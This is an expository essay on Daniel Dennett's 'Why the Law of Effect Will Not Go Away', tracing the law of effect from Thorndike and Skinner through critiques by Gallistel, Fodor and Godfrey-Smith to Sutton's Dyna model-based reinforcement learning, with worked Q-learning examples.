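# Daniel Dennett's "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" and learning machines

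## What Dennett claimed about the law of effect

"Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" is a 1975 essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, reprinted as chapter 5 of his collection *Brainstorms* (1978, pp. 71–89). The law of effect is an old psychological principle that actions followed by reward become more likely to recur. By the time Dennett wrote, most people associated it with behaviourism, which explained behaviour by past stimuli and rewards and distrusted talk of thoughts and beliefs. Dennett agreed with critics that the behaviourist version of the law was too weak to account for human intelligence. But he argued that any adequate psychology must contain the law in some form, because intelligence must ultimately come from a process that produces candidates and selects among them. Richard Sutton later cited the essay. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a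 kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions and the rewards that follow adjust it.

### The law in Thorndike, Hull and Skinner

The psychologist Edward Thorndike came to the law through experiments with cats in the 1890s. A hungry cat shut in a box tried one thing after another until it happened to turn the button that opened the door, and on later trials it turned the button sooner. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, traces the law's name in print to 1905. Thorndike (1911) gave the classic statement of the law in *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Delay also matters a good deal.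 A cat whose door opened one second after it turned the button would learn quickly, but a cat that had to wait five hundred seconds would almost certainly never learn.

Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by behaviour rather than feeling, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. He did not think that the animal learns to expect the reward. As Hearst stresses, Thorndike held that satisfaction only stamps in the bond between situation and response, without becoming part of it. He thought that the law of effect, together with a "law of exercise" by which repetition alone strengthens a bond, accounted for all learning, including imitation and reasoning.

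Thorndike later gave up parts of this. When blindfolded people drew hundreds of four-inch lines without feedback, their lines did not become more uniform, so exercise seemed to count for little. After experiments with chicks, he concluded that punishment barely weakens a response, and he dropped that half of the law of effect. Hearst doubts that the comparison was fair, because the "punishment" was thirty seconds alone in a small space and the reward was a minute of freedom with grain and other chicks.

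Two later behaviourists built systems on the surviving half. Clark Hull called it the law of primary reinforcement and tied reward to the reduction of a need such as hunger. B. F. Skinner called it operant conditioning and defined a reinforcer simply as any event that makes the behaviour before it more probable. In a 1939 letter that Hearst quotes, Skinner told Thorndike that he was "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments".

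### Explaining intelligence without assuming it

Dennett's defence of the law starts from a view of what psychology is for. He writes on page 72 that economists take for granted that people know what they want and act sensibly to get it. That assumption explains why the law of supply and demand holds, and economists need not explain how such sensible creatures came to exist. Political scientists and sociologists make the same assumption, but psychologists have to explain it. In support, Dennett quotes Hull, who says that a primary task of psychology is to understand why behaviour is so generally adaptive.

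Dennett calls an account of intelligence question-begging if it explains intelligence by appealing to something else that is intelligent. One example is an appeal to an intelligent Creator. Another is a theory that puts a clever homunculus, an imagined smaller agent, in control of the nervous system, because the homunculus's cleverness then needs explaining just as much as the person's did.

Darwin's theory of natural selection passes the test because it explains why wings and eyes suit their purposes by starting from variation, inheritance and unequal survival, none of which involves a purpose. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had said that natural selection and the law of effect attract "certain types of mind" because neither needs principles beyond those of physics. Dennett thinks this puts things in the wrong order (pages 73 and 74). On his account, a thinker first accepts that an explanation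 of purpose must not presuppose purpose, then notices that Darwin's is the only such explanation anyone has found. The thinker then has a good reason to be a materialist, because Darwin's explanation happens to be a materialist one. Since mechanism is a consequence of this reasoning, Dennett can address people with no prior liking for it in the rest of the essay.

The law of effect has the same virtue because it has the same structure. Dennett describes a large and varied pool of stimulus-response pairs, put together by chance or something as good as chance. Reinforcers then make some pairs recur more often, and the rest undergo what psychologists already called extinction. Survival here means recurrence, because each occurrence of a response lasts only a moment.

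Thorndike's text suggests that the analogy with natural selection holds even if an animal's responses are fully determined, provided that they do not arise because they will turn out to be useful. He denied that an infant's movements are random, because he thought an animal's nature fixes its response to every situation. But he also denied that being in a difficulty tends in itself to call up the response that ends it, and this second denial corresponds to Darwin's blind variation.

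So Dennett writes on page 74 that a psychologist might join the behaviourists for the same reason a biologist accepts Darwin: their theory clearly does not beg the question and its rivals do. But the theory did not work well enough. Dennett calls its history a run of "ever more sophisticated failures", in which the law explained a lot of learning but never all of it. For example, rats that had wandered through a maze without reward later knew their way around it, which psychologists call latent learning. To save the law, behaviourists supposed that the rats had a curiosity drive and that reducing it had been rewarding them all along. When a person did something intelligent and new, behaviourists supposed that the person must once have been rewarded for something relevantly similar.

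The chapter before this one in *Brainstorms* gives the example of someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber. If people did this only after training, and kept doing it once the robber had shown that the gun was empty, Skinner would have a strong case. They do not behave like that, so Skinner has to suppose that some suitable history of rewards lies behind the act, without knowing which. Dennett says on page 70 that the suitable histories have in common that they taught the person some fact. The behaviourist's explanation therefore still relies on stored information, but describes it more clumsily.

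Dennett says behaviourists begged small questions "to keep from begging the big question". His criticism is fairly mild, and he concedes that evolutionary biologists also make up ancestors to fit the theory, though they can usually check the guess afterwards. He says on page 75 that he will not defend, in so short a space, his conviction that every form of behaviourism is open to this complaint.

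### Gallistel's rats

Dennett still allowed that the behaviourists' law might account for a lot of learning. Later experiments put even that in doubt, in the law's standard setting, where an animal presses a lever for reward. In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel examined why animals show a well-established habit called matching. An animal that gets two thirds of its reward from one place and one third from another spends about two thirds of its time at the first and one third at the second.

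The explanation in the spirit of the law of effect is that the animal compares the rewards it gets per minute at each place and drifts towards the better one. In the usual experiment, a timer sets up the next reward on each lever after an irregular wait, and the reward stays there until the animal presses. The number of rewards from each lever therefore depends mainly on its timer, so long as the animal visits both levers fairly often. Suppose one lever provides rewards nine times as often as the other and a rat divides its time equally. A minute at the rich lever then brings nine times as much as a minute at the poor one. As the rat moves time to the rich lever, the same rewards are spread over more minutes there and fewer at the poor lever. The two rates become equal when the time is split nine to one, so the drift stops at matching. To get there, the rat has to try a series of intermediate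 splits, each for long enough to find out what it yields, so the change has to be slow.

On Gallistel's alternative, the rat estimates how much each lever yields per minute of the session, however long it spends there, and a fixed rule turns the two estimates into visit lengths. Write H1 and H2 for the estimated incomes and d1 and d2 for the average lengths of a visit to each side. The rule is then:

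d1 / d2 = H1 / H2

1/d1 + 1/d2 = a(H1 + H2) + b

where a and b are constants. The first line builds matching in. The second makes the rat switch sides more often when rewards are plentiful. Experience changes H1 and H2 and leaves the rule alone, so a sudden change in the estimates can produce an equally sudden change in behaviour.

Gallistel and three collaborators tested this with rats in a box with two levers, set far enough apart that crossing took at least a second and a half. The reward was a pulse of current through an electrode in the brain, which rats do not tire of. The levers delivered rewards in a ratio of 9:1, 3:1, 1:1, 1:3 or 1:9, always with a total of about 9.4 a minute. At some point in the middle 80 minutes of each two-hour session, the ratio changed without any signal. The experimenters counted one visit to each lever as a cycle. Over more than 100 such changes, the rats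 often moved from one stable division of time between the levers to a very different one within five cycles, and sometimes one cycle seemed to be enough. Gallistel compared the rats with a statistical procedure designed to detect changes in the reward rate as early as possible, and found that they shifted as soon as the record of rewards contained any appreciable evidence of a change.

The full research paper, *The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward* (2001), reports, however, that after many sessions at unchanging rates, the same rats adjusted slowly to a change, and at the start of later sessions they slipped back to their old division of time. That looks more like the law of effect. But a good estimator might also adjust slowly after a long stable period, when a run of unusual results is more likely to be chance, so the slow cases alone don't settle which explanation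 is right.

Gallistel found further support in mice. *Is Matching Innate?* (Gallistel, King and colleagues, 2007) reported that mice with no experience of experiments matched from the outset and did not get better at it with training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that matching is a habit built up by reward. By contrast, *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* explains matching in fruit flies by a learning rule that subtracts the expected reward from the reward received and changes connections based on the difference. It remains unclear whether flies and mammals share a mechanism.

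If Gallistel is right about rats, reward in these experiments gives the animal information about its surroundings and does not strengthen the act that earned it. That would seriously undermine the law as Thorndike and Skinner understood it. It would be less of a problem for Dennett, because Gallistel thinks natural selection built the fixed rule over thousands of generations, and Dennett's account also begins with selection over generations. The estimating is harder to fit into Dennett's account, because a rat that revises an estimate of its income is not obviously selecting one response from a pool.

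### From hard wiring to an inner environment

Dennett proposes keeping the law of effect but changing where it applies. On pages 75 to 79 he describes a sequence of imaginary creatures, each kind with an advantage over the one before.

The simplest creatures are hard-wired. A spider builds a good web because spiders with worse wiring left fewer descendants, and natural selection fully explains this apparent intelligence. But the individual spider learns nothing from how its web turns out and cannot adjust if conditions change.

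Dennett then supposes that some creatures appear whose responses can change during their lives. Most changes will be for the worse, so the creatures need some way of keeping the good ones. He supposes that certain events inside them have an inherited power to make any behaviour-controlling event they act on more likely to recur, and he calls these events reinforcers. In some of the mutants the reinforcers favour harmful behaviour, and in others they make no difference. In a lucky few they accompany food, water, sex and bodily well-being, and those few survive and pass on a capacity to learn. Dennett calls creatures that learn in this way, by repeating what was rewarded, Skinnerian creatures. Skinner held much the same view of where conditioning came from, writing in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that the process "evolved through natural selection" and works on a very different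 time scale.

This implies that a reinforcer is itself a product of selection and strengthens whatever it follows, good or bad. It helps the animal only to the extent that it coincides with what is good for the animal, and the lives of the animal's ancestors determined how closely the two match. Thorndike had noticed that the match can be poor. He listed overeating and alcohol among the most potent human satisfiers, observed that some very useful conditions annoy us, and concluded that "Nature's adaptations are too crude". In an extreme case, Gallistel's rats worked for hours for an electrical pulse that did them no good.

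Skinnerian creatures are also limited because they have to act in order to learn. Wiring that has never produced behaviour has had no effect on the world, so it can't have been rewarded. Learning this way is slow, and a mistake can kill the creature. Yet people, and apparently monkeys, often think of a good course of action and take it without having tried it first. On page 77, Dennett imagines that merely thinking of a solution could affect an environment, which could then send back the right answer. He shows that this is simple to arrange if the creature has a second environment inside its head.

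Dennett uses "inner environment" to mean anything inside a creature that selects among possible behaviours before the creature tries them in the world. He describes it as an input-output box that gives feedback to events in the brain. It need not resemble the outside world in any other way. He again imagines mutants. Some have inner environments that favour bad behaviour, some have ones that do nothing, and a lucky few have ones that mostly favour behaviour that would succeed in the world. These few learn faster and more safely than Skinnerian creatures. Dennett borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase that such an arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Success in the outer world is still the final measure, because it determined which inner environments survived.

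In the last step, the inner environment also changes with experience. Natural selection need not fix all of it in advance, and ordinary conditioning could reshape it during a creature's life, so that the creature learns how to learn. Dennett adds in a footnote on page 79 that conditioning will not be enough here, because someone can tell you just once that a method does not work and you immediately stop considering it. He does not explain how that happens.

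Dennett shows that each step is coherent and would bring an advantage, but he offers no fossils or experiments as evidence. He puts "predict" in quotation marks when he says that we could predict the appearance of such creatures. An advantage does not guarantee that the right mutation occurs, or that a brain able to do the work is worth the energy it uses. The sequence does establish that a creature could try things out in its head without any part of it being intelligent at the start. The behaviourists had assumed that selection must take place outside the skin, but the law of effect does not require that. Dennett's stronger claim, that genuine learning has to involve selection, rests on a separate argument.

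Twenty years later, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett named the sequence the "Tower of Generate-and-Test" and added a level at the top, as Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Dennett now called hard-wired creatures Darwinian and creatures that test options internally Popperian, while Skinnerian creatures kept their name. The new top level was for Gregorian creatures, which use language and other social tools to take over what others have discovered. Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who counts the 1975 essay among his favourites, thinks the tower leaves out classical conditioning, which is learning that one event predicts another.

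### Can blind selection pick out the right feature?

Dennett takes the likeness between Darwin's theory and Skinner's as a point in favour of both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accepted the likeness in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) and concluded that Darwin's theory has the same faults as Skinner's. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009), Harnad reconstructed the argument from lectures Fodor gave in Montreal and answered it point by point.

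The argument concerns features that occur together. If a trainer rewards a pigeon for choosing a green triangle, the history of rewards fits three possibilities: the pigeon has learned to choose green things, triangles, or only green triangles. Evolution raises the same difficulty. If swift foxes also have smooth tails and leave more young, the record of which foxes survived does not show which trait was selected for. We can ask a dog breeder which trait was intended, but nature has no intentions to ask about. So on Fodor's view, to say that natural selection "selects for" a trait is either to assume a mind without admitting it or to say only that the survivors survived.

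Dennett had dealt with part of this in 1975, while asking whether an inner environment could work at all. Any selector made of brain tissue, he writes on page 79, is ultimately a mechanical sorter, and it can respond only to the physical features of what it sorts, not to usefulness as such. Its choices will therefore beat chance only if those features normally go with a particular function in the control of behaviour. A machine that sorts letters by the colour of the envelope, for example, sorts them correctly only if each district uses its own colour. Dennett points out that conditioning has always had the same requirement, because rewarding a type of movement is useful only if movements of that type usually have the same effect on the world.

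This removes the need for a mind that knows which feature matters. Selecting either the feature or the function also selects the other when they occur together, but selection goes wrong when they don't, as Thorndike's drinkers illustrate. Harnad's reply is consistent with this. He says natural selection doesn't distinguish the fox's speed from its tail until one of them becomes a disadvantage. Biologists can find out by experiment which trait helped the fox survive and reproduce, just as a psychologist can show the pigeon a green square and a red triangle. Harnad considers this ordinary science and no embarrassment to Darwin or, on this point, to Skinner.

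Harnad does not defend Skinner much further. He agrees that both theories rest on random variation and on retention by consequences, but says that "the analogy ends there". Evolution had four billion years of trials, while a child has about four years to acquire a language. Harnad follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in holding that the child hears far too little to learn the deepest rules of grammar from reward and correction. Other linguists dispute this. Harnad also complains that even when trial and error produces a skill, an account of past rewards leaves out the learner's design, which made the learning possible. Dennett could accept this second complaint entirely, because his inner environment is a first sketch of such a design, though with very little detail.

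Fodor's argument has more force against something Dennett says next. On page 80, Dennett claims that once selection has given a type of brain event a regular job in a well-designed system, we can say that the event has a meaning, as a map or a true belief does. A response can be useful without distinguishing between features that always occur together, but meaning is supposed to be more exact. If everything green in a pigeon's world is also a triangle, selection can give the bird a perfectly good response, but the history of that selection doesn't determine whether the response is about the colour or the shape.

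## The argument that all learning is generate-and-test

Dennett's argument that learning has to involve selection starts from artificial intelligence (AI), where programmers often used a technique called generate-and-test. One part of a program, the generator, produces candidate solutions to a problem, and another part, the tester, accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. The tester plays the role of Dennett's inner environment. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, had already written that all human problem solving consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Dennett finds this plausible, but he thinks we can know it before doing any psychology, and that Simon could not have concluded it from a survey of people solving problems.

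Dennett's argument, on page 82 of *Brainstorms*, has two premises. The first is that AI studies every possible kind of intelligence, because AI researchers may use any design that works. The second is that an AI program can learn only by generate-and-test. If both are true, all learning involves generate-and-test, and an adequate psychology has to include it. He says both premises need more support.

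### Why AI would cover every kind of intelligence

An AI programmer starts with a task that seems to need intelligence, such as understanding questions in English. The programmer splits it into smaller tasks, such as recognising that something is a question, telling its subject from its predicate and ignoring irrelevant readings. The program is then a committee of homunculi, each with a job that still takes some intelligence. The programmer splits each job again and gives the pieces to stupider homunculi, until those at the bottom only do things a machine can do, such as add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers.

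Dennett describes the intelligence assumed at the start as a loan, which the programmer has repaid once the program runs. In a footnote on page 81, he says it was "a big mistake" to have mocked theories that replaced the little man in the brain with a committee, since a committee with stupider and stupider members is how a theorist repays the loan.

But this shows only that AI can explain some intelligence without begging the question. A dualist, who believes that the mind is not physical, could object that AI studies only the kinds of intelligence a machine can have. Dennett answers with Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step without insight. Dennett says "any fool can do" such procedures.

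A psychology that explains intelligence without assuming it must divide the mind into parts, the smallest of which need no intelligence. If Church's thesis is true, a computer can do the tasks of these smallest parts. Requiring a theory to be mechanical therefore rules out only theories that already fail to explain intelligence. A dualist must either deny Church's thesis or leave some intelligence unexplained.

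Dennett admits that this depends on two assumptions that nobody can prove. One is Church's thesis, which connects an exact idea, the Turing machine, with the informal idea of a step that needs no insight. The other is that an adequate and complete psychology is possible in principle. His opponents are more likely to resist the second. Someone who thinks intelligence has no further explanation will see no reason why the smallest parts of a mind must be stupid. Dennett's argument will not persuade that person, who has given up on the task Dennett sets for psychology.

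### The argument from information

The second premise looks false at first, and Dennett grants that many sophisticated programs do without generate-and-test. In those programs the programmer worked out the right steps beforehand, so he compares them to hard-wired creatures like the spider. A programmer may go on improving such a program for years, but the program itself learns nothing. The hard part is "to get the teacher out of the learner". Dennett therefore treats learning as self-design, and on pages 84 and 85 he argues roughly as follows:

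1. When a system learns, it ends up with a new design that it did not have before.
2. It takes information to pick out this design from all the other possible ones. The information must come from outside the system, from inside it, or from both.
3. If it all came from outside, something else imposed the design, and the system did not redesign itself.
4. If it all came from inside, and the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system did not redesign itself either. Some earlier process had designed it to reach this stage.
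5. In every other case, the old design leaves open what the new one will be. Something arbitrary has to help settle it, either a random event inside the system or an input that happens to reach it.
6. Arbitrary contributions will improve the design more often than chance only if the old design can reject some of them, using information it already has.
7. So one process supplies candidates and another accepts or rejects them, which is generate-and-test.

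If a programmer raises the value that a chess program gives to a bishop, the new design comes from outside the program (step 3). If the program's code makes it switch to a different set of piece values once ten pieces are left, the new design was already in the program (step 4). But if the program changes the bishop's value at random, plays a hundred games, and keeps the change only if it wins more often, nobody has worked out the new value in advance. The program improves because it can discard bad values.

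Dennett cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman's point that a fully deterministic machine can supply the random part, as long as the program does not determine the result. Step 3 also does not rule out most teaching, because what a pupil makes of a lesson depends partly on what was already in the pupil's head.

Dennett calls the argument "as intuitive as it is sketchy", and the weak point is in steps 5 and 6. He explains "arbitrary" as "undesigned or fortuitous", which covers two different cases. A random change to the value a chess program gives a bishop is undesigned, and nothing about the change indicates whether it will help, so the program has to test it. A noise that regularly comes just before food is also undesigned from the animal's point of view. But the noise carries information about food, and the animal might be able to use that information directly, without trying out alternatives.

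### Learning that one event predicts another

This seems to happen in classical conditioning, which Godfrey-Smith uses as a counterexample to Dennett. The standard case is Pavlov's dogs, which heard a bell before they got food and came to respond to the bell as they did to food.

A made-up example with three neurons shows how little this kind of learning needs. Neuron A fires when there is food in a dog's mouth, neuron B fires when a bell rings, and neuron C makes the dog salivate. C fires whenever its input reaches 1. A's link to C has a strength of 1, so food alone makes the dog salivate. B's link to C starts at 0, so the bell does nothing. B's link follows Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends fire together. Each time the bell rings while there is food in the dog's mouth, A makes C fire while B is also firing, and B's link grows by, say, 0.25.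 After four pairings it reaches 1, and the bell alone makes the dog salivate.

The dog did not try out any action, and no reward strengthened one. The food mattered only because it made A fire. Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal could learn in this way even if it could not tell good outcomes from bad. This still counts as learning by Dennett's own standard, because the dog's old design did not determine whether it would respond to a bell, a whistle or a light.

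In natural selection and in the law of effect, variants come first and their consequences determine which ones last. The dog's brain, by contrast, holds no rival links, and B's link would grow just as fast if salivating early did the dog no good. Godfrey-Smith uses an older word, "instructive", to contrast such processes with selective ones. Dennett could reply that the three neurons do contain a test, because B's link grows only when C fires at the same moment, so a sound that never accompanies food leaves no trace. Step 5 allows candidates to come from outside, so he could say that the world generates sounds and the dog's brain rejects most of them. But this makes the idea of a test very thin, since photographic film also changes only where light strikes it, and we wouldn't say that the film had tested anything.

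Real conditioning is usually more complicated. As the psychologist Anthony Dickinson notes, an animal that linked any two events that occurred together would pick up superstitions from chance pairings. Many animals instead track whether one event really predicts the other. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats first drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime. Some then got a lime drink without sugar, and these rats later liked orange more than did rats whose lime drink had been sweet. They behaved as if they had worked out that the sweetness came with the orange. Although a defender of Dennett might look for generate-and-test here, Dennett's claim is about all genuine learning, so a simple case without generate-and-test is enough to refute it, and Godfrey-Smith thinks conditioning presumably first evolved in a simple form.

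Some specialists doubt that the two kinds of conditioning are separate. A rat that presses a lever for food could be said to have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, much as a bell does. Godfrey-Smith replies that this knowledge would not make the rat press. A rat capable only of classical conditioning could expect food whenever the lever happened to go down, but would have no reason to push it. To learn to repeat the press, the rat needs some way for the results of its actions to affect what it does later, and Hebb's rule alone does not provide that.

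There may also be animals that learn only in the simpler way. Godfrey-Smith draws on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, in which classical conditioning is much more widespread than learning from reward. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can be classically conditioned, but the review lists no reports of it learning from reward. Researchers may have used the wrong stimuli or left negative results unpublished, which weakens this evidence, but the worm is one of the most closely studied animals. If the pattern is right, evolution produced learning without reward first and built learning from reward on top of it.

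Dennett could reply with an argument he makes on page 86 of *Brainstorms*. Simon had observed that generate-and-test works poorly unless the generator mostly produces likely candidates. Dennett argues that this selectivity is either learned or innate, and that in both cases the explanation ends in an earlier round of generate-and-test, which for innate selectivity was natural selection. He could say the same of the dog. Natural selection built the rule that strengthens B's link, and it also connected A to C, without which the bell would have had no useful response to trigger.

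Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection has "a kind of overall primacy". But he writes that when selection built the first psychological adaptation in his sequence, "it built not more selection but something else".

This seems right, and Dennett's treatment of the spider supports it. Natural selection built the spider's wiring too, but Dennett denies that the spider learns, because the selection was over before the spider existed. He therefore can't count the same sort of earlier selection as the generate-and-test in a dog's learning. The reply still supports a weaker claim, that every ability to learn ultimately comes from selection. This doesn't show that learning itself always works by selection, but it is enough to keep psychology from begging the question, which was Dennett's original aim.

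Dennett's response to Godfrey-Smith's chapter, "Reflections on Peter Godfrey-Smith", appears in the same book, *The Philosophy of Daniel Dennett* (2018), edited by Bryce Huebner. Dennett also restated the stronger thesis that year in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), where he maintained that any explanation of learning or intelligence must bring in something like natural selection again to avoid begging the question. There he also put Darwin's hope that the association of ideas could explain minds of every grade alongside Skinner's hope for conditioning by reward, as though the two were much the same, whereas Godfrey-Smith's objection depends on distinguishing them.

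Dennett and Godfrey-Smith also describe learned food aversions differently. A rat that falls ill after eating something with a distinctive smell may avoid that smell from then on, after a single experience. Dennett places such a rat between creatures that learn by blind trial and creatures that test options in their heads, because its learning mechanism contains a built-in hint about what to avoid. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a similar aversion in nematodes may be classical conditioning, in which a taste becomes linked to a feeling of unease that the worm already avoids. If he is right, the built-in hint leads to the aversion without any testing.

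### Who does the inventing?

Dennett begins and ends his essay with human invention. The poet Paul Valéry wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", meaning two parts of the same person. One part makes up combinations, and the other recognises which are worth having. Dennett thinks his argument vindicates this. Valéry added that genius lies mainly in the choosing, but Dennett disagrees. When two people work together, the one who produces the ideas may rarely have a bad one, which leaves the other little to do but accept them. Other people produce ideas of very uneven quality and need a severe editor.

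Selection long before can make a generator this good, so Dennett says we can't tell just by looking whether a stroke of genius is a new invention or the late result of an old one. Einstein may have created his insights as he thought, or his genes and upbringing may have guaranteed them, but Dennett believes it matters very little which.

In a 1908 lecture, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described a night when he had drunk black coffee and could not sleep. Ideas "rose in crowds" and collided until pairs of them locked together. He believed he was watching work that normally goes on unconsciously, and he did not like what it implied. Either his unconscious self had better judgement than his conscious self, which he said he would hate to accept, or it was an automaton that blindly tried everything. Dennett is sceptical about how much Poincaré observed, but he takes the discomfort seriously.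 He adds that being the tester is no more flattering than being the generator, because a tester can only wait for whatever the generator supplies.

Dennett thinks people dislike the law of effect largely because they confuse explaining intelligence with explaining it away. An explanation of intelligence that does not assume intelligence must end in parts that are not intelligent, so anyone who searches among those parts for a creative self will be disappointed. But the person made of those parts can still be creative. Dennett writes that Poincaré was certainly a genius, even though none of his parts was.

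Dennett returned to the subject a quarter of a century later in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001). A critic of Darwin had complained in 1868 that the theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in place of "Absolute Wisdom" as the source of everything well made. Dennett accepts the description and applies it to art. He does not believe Picasso's reported claim that he did not search but found, because he has walked through an exhibition with dozens of Picasso's variations on a single theme. He says genius involves generate-and-test "all the way down". He concedes that once selection has produced a mind, it often makes more sense to describe a person with projects and hopes than a heap of trial-and-error processes.

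The address also gives more weight to where the searching takes place. Dennett imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished text in its memory, Frankenstein is the author. But if he gave it only a stock of false memories and a desire to write, and Spakesheare then searched those memories, tried out scenes and scrapped most of them, it did most of the work itself. Dennett expects no sharp line between these extremes, and he thinks that people settle such cases by convention.

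He takes the same view of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. None of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov, so Dennett gives the credit to Deep Blue. He also denies that Kasparov finds moves in an entirely different way. Kasparov can ignore many positions that the computer has to check, but Dennett regards this as a search with better shortcuts. He admits that he may seem to be begging the question, and answers that "no other way of getting the work done has ever been articulated". This is more modest than the 1975 argument, which was meant to show that there could be no other way. Classical conditioning is another way to do some design work, but only for a much simpler job, and it gives no hint of how anyone could find a good chess move.

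## Reinforcement learning that plans: Sutton's Dyna

Richard Sutton cited Dennett's essay more than once while working out how a program that learns from reward could also plan. In a 1991 paper on Dyna, his design for such a program, he described planning as trying things out in one's head, and cited Dennett's essay, the psychologist Kenneth Craik and his own earlier work with Andrew Barto for the idea. *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks* (Sutton and Pinette, 1985) had already listed the essay among theories that treat thinking as largely building and using internal models of the world.

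The citations show that Sutton knew the essay and acknowledged it as a precedent, but not that Dyna came from it. Sutton and Barto have since written that psychological accounts of thought strongly influenced their view of planning, but they give Dennett's as one example among several. The ideas Dyna combined were also older than the essay. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that made random choices, kept them after a "pleasure" signal and cancelled them after a "pain" signal. In the 1960s John Andreae, a researcher in New Zealand, built a trial-and-error learner with an internal model of its world.

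### Learning a maze before there is any reward

Sutton and Pinette wanted to know whether a simple network could learn a model of its surroundings just by moving through them. Each unit in their network stood for one place in a simulated maze. At every step, the network predicted how often it would visit each place in the near future, with later visits counting for less. Write x for the signal marking the current place, z for the prediction made there and z′ for the prediction made one step later. The network adjusted its connections to bring z closer to

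x + γz′

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later visits lose weight. Reward has no special role in this rule. The network corrects each prediction using what it sees next.

The main experiment used a maze of ten places. At four of them, turning right led to the goal faster than turning left. Sutton and Pinette compared a program that built a model of the maze with one that did not. For the first 100 circuits there was no reward, and the model-building program wandered at random and learned the layout. For the next 100 circuits, reaching the goal brought a reward. In all ten runs, the model-building program was taking the best route, or close to it, after three rewarded circuits. The program without a model improved over the 100 circuits but stayed erratic and far from the best route, even though Sutton and Pinette had chosen the best settings for it and had made no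 such effort for the model-building program.

The program without a model did badly because the slow turnings also led to reward eventually, so it could easily settle on one of them. The program with a model needed to find the reward only once. It could then use the model to predict how near the reward was from any place in the maze, and it strengthened whichever turning brought it closer by the model's estimate.

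Sutton and Pinette designed the experiment to match studies of latent learning in rats. Behaviourists had attributed this learning to a curiosity drive, but the program had no such drive and received its first reward on circuit 101. The result shows that a simple mechanism can learn a maze without any hidden reward, though it doesn't show how rats learn mazes.

The program did not yet try out actions internally, however. Its model covered which places tend to follow which, but not what would happen if it turned left or right. It still had to make a turn in the maze before it could strengthen the tendency to make that turn.

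### How Dyna works

Dyna's model predicts the results of actions, so the program can practise on the model as well as on the world. The version described here, Dyna-Q, uses Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. For every state x and action a, the program stores a number Q(x, a), its estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state x. It then repeats these steps:

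1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or imagined.
2. Take the current state as x if the experience is real. Otherwise pick some state to imagine.
3. Choose an action a.
4. Get the next state y and the reward r, from the world if the experience is real and from the model if it is imagined.
5. If the experience was real, update the model to match what happened.
6. Move Q(x, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(y, b).

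In the target, b stands for any action available in y, so max Q(y, b) is the value of the best such action. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The target is therefore the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Step 6 is the same for real and imagined experience.

Suppose a corridor has three places, A, B and C, followed by a goal. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. No other move brings a reward. In this example, γ is 0.9, all the values start at 0, and each update replaces the old value with the target. On the first real run, the steps from A to B and from B to C both have targets of 0, because neither step brings a reward and all the values are still 0. The step from C to the goal has a target of 1, so the run changes only the value of moving forward from C.

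Now the program replays these moves in its model. Moving forward from B brings no reward but leads to C, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving forward from A leads to B, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The program has valued the whole corridor without taking another real step. Without the model, it would have needed two more real runs, one to update B and another to update A. Replaying A before B would leave A at 0, so a program that picks states at random will waste some replays.

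So far the program has only made predictions, because there was only one move to make in each place. Suppose it has also stepped back from B to A. Replaying that move gives it a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Going forward from B has a higher value, 0.9, so the program will now prefer it. The program has chosen between two options by comparing their consequences entirely internally.

Imagined experience can greatly reduce the real experience a program needs. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested a close relative of Dyna-Q on a six-by-nine grid with some walls. The program could move in four directions and was rewarded only at the goal. He compared programs that had 0, 10 or 100 imagined experiences for each real one, and averaged each program's results over 100 runs. With 100 imagined experiences for each real one, the program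 had usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the program with no imagined experience had learned only the final step before the goal, while the program with 100 had learned what to do across much of the maze.

### When the model is wrong

A program that practises on a model also learns the model's mistakes. Sutton tested this by changing the maze after the programs had learned it. When he blocked the short route and opened a longer one, both versions of Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps, but the older related program got almost no further reward.

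The programs had more trouble detecting an improvement. In another test, Sutton let them learn a long route for 3,000 steps and then opened a shortcut, leaving the long route in place. Ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. The long route still worked, so the program kept using it and never got the experience that would have corrected its outdated model. Popper wrote of letting our hypotheses die in our stead, but a program that tests hypotheses against a wrong model also rejects good ones.

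Sutton fixed this by adding a bonus to the value of any action the program had not tried for a long time. The bonus was ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the program last tried the action in that place and ε is a small constant. Only the program with this bonus found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, this program had received slightly less reward than it could have, because it kept retrying actions whose results had not changed.

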